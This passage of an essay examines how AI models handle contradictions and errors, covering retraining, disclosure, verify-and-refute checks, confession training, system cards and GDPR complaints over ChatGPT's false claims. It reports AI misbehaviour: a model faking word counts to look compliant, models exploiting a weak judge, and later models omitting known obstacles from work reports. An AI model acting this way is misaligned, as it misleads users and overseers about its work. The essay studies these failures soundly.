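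Agolli argues that a conflict between a model's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't by itself show which should change. In one of his cases, an auditing agent concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. When the agent assesses its own work, it rightly rejects the conclusion. In the other case, an agent finds a software security flaw by sound reasoning. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this are usually defective, and the agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, but the warning is mistaken.

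A veto would correct the auditor but make the security agent drop a sound conclusion. Rewarding agreement could make either agent worse, because the auditor could earn the reward by learning to approve its bad conclusion.

The best defence of the veto is that an agent can't tell which warnings are mistaken, so it should follow them all if most are right. Agolli replies with an invented example of 1,000 conclusions that have each drawn a warning, 900 based on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and giving up either kind scores nothing. An agent that gives up all 1,000 scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores −800.

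Now suppose that the process that decides which conclusions to keep responds to an internal signal, perhaps a kind of confidence, that the self-assessment can't use. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. By keeping a conclusion only when the signal is present, the agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones, and scores 50. The self-assessment has different information, and it divides the kept conclusions like this:

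| Self-assessment of kept conclusions | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Rejects | 57 | 44 |

The veto would withdraw the conclusions in the bottom row and lower the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The self-assessment is much less reliable on the conclusions a veto would affect, because those are the ones where an agent with other information disagrees with it.

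Agolli therefore proposes that an agent should check a conclusion further when its self-assessment is negative, and should be forced to withdraw the conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's judgement. In the example, more than two-fifths of the disputed conclusions are defective, compared with 1 in 39 of the approved ones, so the self-assessment is still a good guide to which conclusions to check before reporting.

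The claim that a conflict doesn't show which side is wrong doesn't depend on these figures or on whether models have beliefs, but the case against the veto does depend on the figures. If the agent loses two points instead of one for keeping a defective conclusion, it scores 5 without the veto and 36 with it. The veto is better whenever the penalty for keeping a defective conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the reward for keeping a sound one, which seems likely in fields such as medicine. Agolli states that the equal weights are an assumption, and he accepts that a warning may justify delaying an action even when the agent should keep its conclusion.

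The argument also assumes that some AI agents can use information about their own reasoning that their self-assessment can't. Some evidence for this comes from a study Agolli cites, in which a probe scored 0.85 at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model's own judgement scored 0.74, and chance is 0.5. But that study measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a signal of sound reasoning guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning, or that its self-assessment can't use that signal. He suggests altering the signal to see whether the agent's conclusions change while its self-assessments stay the same. Until someone runs such a test, a veto may still be the better policy for existing models.

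The evidence that rewarding agreement can backfire is more direct, though none of the studies Agolli cites trained for exactly the kind of agreement he discusses. In one, models rewarded according to their own grades gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate. In another, a model's performance suddenly collapsed after prolonged training on the majority vote of its own answers. Hejabi and colleagues' gains from majority voting may therefore not continue if a developer keeps training.

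### When retraining fits

Retraining is most justified when a model has a stable false belief. Suppose a model gives 1934 as the year a bridge opened, whatever the wording or language of the question, its other answers fit that date, and the developer has reliable evidence that the bridge opened in 1932. Asking the model again or taking a vote among its answers would only confirm the mistake. Training on varied documents that use the right date has the best chance of changing the related answers too.

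The developer should test the model before and after training, using questions that don't appear in the documents:

- Reworded and translated questions should all get 1932.
- The centenary and anything else that follows from the date should change with it.
- Other bridges that opened in 1934 should keep their dates.
- The model should stand by 1932 when a user insists on 1934 without evidence, and shouldn't call 1932 a mistake when asked to criticise a text that gives that date.

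If the model is guessing, training it on the right date may be easier, since it has no settled answer to override. If it already gives the right date under some prompts, the developer can check that date against a reliable source and then train the model to give it under the other prompts too.

Retraining costs money and can do damage that is easy to miss. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per fact generating documents, or $16 with a cheaper model, so correcting 1,000 bridges separately would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, not including training. Their models also tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from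 invented ones, although their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed. We don't know whether training on true facts would do the same damage.

For many obscure facts, putting a reliable record in the model's context is simpler than retraining, and an editor can correct the record later. If nobody has a reliable record, training the model to settle on one date may make matters worse, because users would no longer see the conflicting answers that might lead them to check the date.

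## What should be disclosed when a contradiction cannot be removed?

A developer can retrain a model on a disputed date only if someone knows the right one, and sometimes nobody does. Even when a right answer exists, no developer can look up every fact that a model might get wrong. The remaining remedy is disclosure, which warns people about a contradiction without removing it. A model can mark an answer as doubtful for the user, and a developer can publish how often its models make errors. A developer is also accountable to people whom its models describe falsely, some of whom may never have used the models.

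### What a model can tell its user

Suppose a model gives 1932 as a bridge's opening year in 70% of conversations and 1934 in the rest. It could decline to answer, give 1932 with 70% confidence, or report that its answers are split between the two years, instead of stating either year without qualification.

Declining to answer avoids a false statement but withholds useful information. Someone who only wants to know whether the bridge opened before 1940 could have used the two years. Stating a confidence level keeps more of this information but helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, models' stated confidence did no better than chance on SimpleQA questions. Reporting both years doesn't require the model to judge its own reliability, and it shows the reader what to look up.

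A model can't report on its own how its answers split across conversations, because one conversation contains no record of the others. The chatbot's software would have to run the question several times, as researchers do to measure semantic entropy, and show the user the result. Running it ten times costs roughly ten times as much.

Some tests now score models higher for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of results for current models, includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining has no effect. This matches the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would get 0. The best score in November 2026 was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon,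 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Tom's Hardware also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate in its headline, which doesn't follow from the top score. Artificial Analysis measures hallucination separately, as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, among those it doesn't get right. It reports a rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. If Carbon's two figures come from the same version of the test, it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declines the rest.

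A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. One that always declines to answer has a rate of zero but is useless to someone looking up a date. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

### Asking a model both to verify and to refute

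A warning is more useful if it distinguishes a model with conflicting information from a model with none. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, try to do this by combining a language model with a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. The logic needs a truth value for each basic claim, and it gets these values from the model:

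1. A program asks the model to verify the claim. The model ends its reply with "verified" or "cannot verify".
2. In a separate prompt, the program asks the model to refute the claim. The model ends with "refuted" or "cannot refute".
3. The program repeats both prompts and takes the majority result for each.
4. It combines the two results into one truth value and stores it permanently, so that the claim keeps the same value throughout the reasoning.

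The four combinations correspond to Belnap's four values. The table shows the average results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick on 400 claims made from SimpleQA questions. Half of the claims are true.

| Result | Interpretation | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, not refuted | True | 22.8% |
| Refuted, not verified | False | 35.7% |
| Both verified and refuted | Conflicting information | 31.0% |
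| Neither | No information | 10.6% |

The method gives a verdict only in the first two cases. Allen and colleagues compared it with asking the model once whether each claim is true, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights true and false claims equally. On the SimpleQA claims, the single question scored 0.657 on all the claims, while the pair of questions scored 0.736 on the 58.4% for which it gave a verdict. Across both test sets and all six models, the score rose by an average of 0.062 and the share of claims with a verdict fell by 46 percentage points.

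Allen and colleagues call this trade-off "not a limitation but a feature", but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm mistakes do. If we treat the F1 scores roughly as shares of right verdicts, asking the single question gives 66 right verdicts and 34 wrong ones per 100 SimpleQA claims. Asking the pair of questions gives 43 right and 15 wrong, with no verdict on the other 42. The pair therefore avoids 19 wrong verdicts but loses 23 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is likely for a question about a drug and less likely for one about a video game. Asking the pair also takes about twice as much time and text.

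It is less clear that the method can tell conflict from ignorance. Allen and colleagues argue that when a model both verifies and refutes a claim, its stored information is contradictory, and no rewording could resolve this. But with one style of prompt, OpenAI's models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the SimpleQA claims and did neither for only about 0.1%, while Anthropic's models did both for 19.6% and neither for 30.4%. It seems unlikely that OpenAI's models had three times as much contradictory information about the same subjects. They may have tended to verify a claim when told to verify it and refute it when told to refute it.

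A failure to verify or refute a claim also doesn't always indicate ignorance. In one example, the model can't verify that America was discovered in 1492, because Indigenous peoples and Norse explorers were there earlier, and can't refute it, because it is accurate from the standpoint of European history. The model has the relevant facts and the claim is ambiguous, although Allen and colleagues describe this as a gap in the model's knowledge. A chatbot that reported "no information" here would mislead its user.

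The method is more convincing for checking a knowledge base. Allen and colleagues applied it to 228 statements about medicines and 712 more that a program had inferred from them, including that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. When the model refuted an inferred statement, the program marked it as contradictory and went on reasoning about the others. It found 92 contradictions, so a pharmacist could start by checking about a tenth of the statements. These contradictions are between the knowledge base and the model, so they don't show that the model contradicted itself.

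Allen and colleagues also prove that getting truth values from a model in this way leaves the logic sound and complete, which means the program can prove every conclusion that follows in the logic and no others. The proof doesn't cover whether the model's verdicts are true. If the model wrongly verifies a claim at the start, the program stores the mistake and reasons from it.

### Training a model to report its failings

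OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the answer's score, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

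In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model adds a word count after each sentence so that the letter appears to comply, but some of the counts are wrong. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 91% if it broke them in half of the cases, but only 56% if it broke them in a tenth.

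OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction. According to OpenAI, admitting to the cheating was the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

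Confessions are less suited to factual contradictions. OpenAI found that almost all missing confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. A model with a stable false belief about a bridge's opening date therefore won't confess to the error. A confession also covers only the latest answer, so it won't include a different date the model gave another user. The model writes a confession only when prompted by a system message, so users may never see one.

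Later models still have problems with ordinary reports to users. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of how it reported its work to users, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, released in November, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

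### What developers tell the public

OpenAI's Model Spec states how the company's models should behave. Its first version, from 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, "probably 1932" is better than no answer if the bridge opened in 1932 and worse if it didn't. The ranking doesn't give the size of either difference, so it doesn't determine whether a model that is 70% sure should answer.

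In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and own their mistakes without excessive self-criticism. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes one of Anthropic's test reports and gives the company's definition of honesty, which includes asserting only what the model believes to be true and not guessing when its confidence is low. This definition assumes that the model has beliefs. If the bridge model has no belief about the date, it breaks the rule by asserting either year.

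The second kind of document is the system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. Its factual error rates are hard to interpret without knowing which questions the developer asked the model. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if the questions were the same, but it doesn't show how often either model contradicts itself. A model can make fewer false statements by declining more often, by learning more facts, or by always giving the more probable of two dates.

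One recent figure comes closer to measuring consistency. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). But models that differ greatly in consistency could get this score. A model that gave the same answer to each question every time, right for 62.5% of them and wrong for the rest, would never contradict itself. A model with a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would get about the same score on average, but would give conflicting answers to more than a third of the questions. Readers could tell these cases apart only if OpenAI published how often the five answers agreed.

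System cards also include findings that their publishers would probably prefer not to have. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concluded that the model was poorly calibrated about novelty and tended to overestimate how new minor variations on existing work were. A scientist who knows this can search the literature before trusting the model's claim that an idea is new.

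Developers correct their system cards as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated list of changes. One of them, made 19 days after publication, gives new values for a set of medical tests that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings. This is a more thorough retraction than a chatbot normally makes, because anyone who opens the card can see what changed and why. OpenAI has also launched a web page for publishing hallucination rates after a model's release (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*).

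### People whom a model describes falsely

Most of the bridge examples assume that someone has to find the right answer. When a model makes a false claim about a living person, that person usually knows the truth already. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires personal data to be accurate. noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, points out in a complaint against OpenAI that those who control the data must take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct inaccuracies without delay. People also have a right to get false data about them corrected.

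noyb's first complaint about ChatGPT's errors, in April 2024, concerned the birthday of its founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT repeatedly got the date wrong instead of saying that it didn't have it. By noyb's account in TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because this was impossible. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* adds that OpenAI claimed it could only block the information from appearing in response to certain prompts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes blocking as OpenAI's usual offer.

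Blocking is cruder than Wikidata's ranks, which let an editor mark one date as wrong and keep the right one visible. Blocking answers about Schrems's birthday stops the chatbot from giving the right date as well as the wrong one. The claim that correction is impossible is true only if OpenAI meant that it couldn't find and replace a single entry in the weights, since fine-tuning or a document in the context can change the date a model gives.

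The second complaint, from March 2025, is far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who isn't a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It invented a story in which a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The story included his real home town and the correct number of sons. noyb reports that when Holmen complained to OpenAI, the company sent a template response. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to limit the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to impose a fine.

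We can't tell from a single answer whether ChatGPT believed the story, though Fortune (2025) wrote that it appeared to. The model may have been guessing what a text about an unfamiliar Norwegian name would contain. Training against the story could remove it if the weights reliably produced it, but if it was a guess, the model could still invent another the next time someone asked about the man. In that case, training the model to decline questions about people it has no information on would help more.

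TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, though noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system. In its complaint, noyb says only that web search might make the false output less likely.

The case is still open. As of October 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. noyb had tried to avoid this regulator, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about ChatGPT and that OpenAI had probably opened the office to benefit from the regulator's inaction.

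It isn't settled when the accuracy rule covers invented statements. Jansen says their status as personal data depends on whether they appear fictional or factual. This resembles the distinction between a stated belief and a line written for a character. ChatGPT's reply to Holmen read like a factual biography.

The outcome in Canada relies more on disclosure. Regulators there found that users could not correct the personal data OpenAI had collected about them, and criticised the company's efforts to acknowledge that some of ChatGPT's answers were inaccurate. OpenAI agreed to explain better how users can challenge an answer's accuracy, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. This explanation will be useful only if a challenge can lead to a correction.

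### Who does the checking

The case for disclosure is strongest when nobody has a reliable answer. If the county register dates an event to 1932, a newspaper dates it to 1934 and no other record survives, disclosing the disagreement gives the user all the available information about the date.

Disclosure also moves work from the developer to the reader. In Allen and colleagues' tests, someone who relied on the pair of questions would have to look up about 42 of every 100 claims and would still get 15 wrong verdicts without a warning. The model could probably have judged more than half of those 42 claims correctly if asked once. A reader who keeps looking up answers that turn out to be right may start to ignore the warnings. OpenAI treats some caveats as a fault for a related reason. The GPT-6 Astra System Card reports that the model is less likely to add excessive caveats, though this refers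 to sensitive requests, not doubtful facts.

A general disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, avoids this problem only because it gives no information about any particular answer. It applies equally to an answer about a well-known capital city and one about an obscure bridge. noyb takes OpenAI's statement that its output may be inaccurate as an admission that the model can't comply with the accuracy rule. OpenAI could reply that the law requires reasonable steps, not perfect accuracy, and that a warning is one such step. But a warning doesn't correct anything, so it can't replace a correction that the developer could reasonably make.

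What a developer can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on how many people are affected. If 1,000 people ask about the bridge and each spends five minutes checking the register, together they spend 83 hours on something the developer could look up once. So when many people ask and a reliable record exists, the developer should correct the answer and use a warning only until then. For a fact that one person a year asks about, a specific warning may be all that anyone can reasonably expect.

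This calculation leaves out the person a false answer describes. Holmen already knew the story was false, so he didn't need a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. He told noyb he was most scared that someone else could read the story and believe it.
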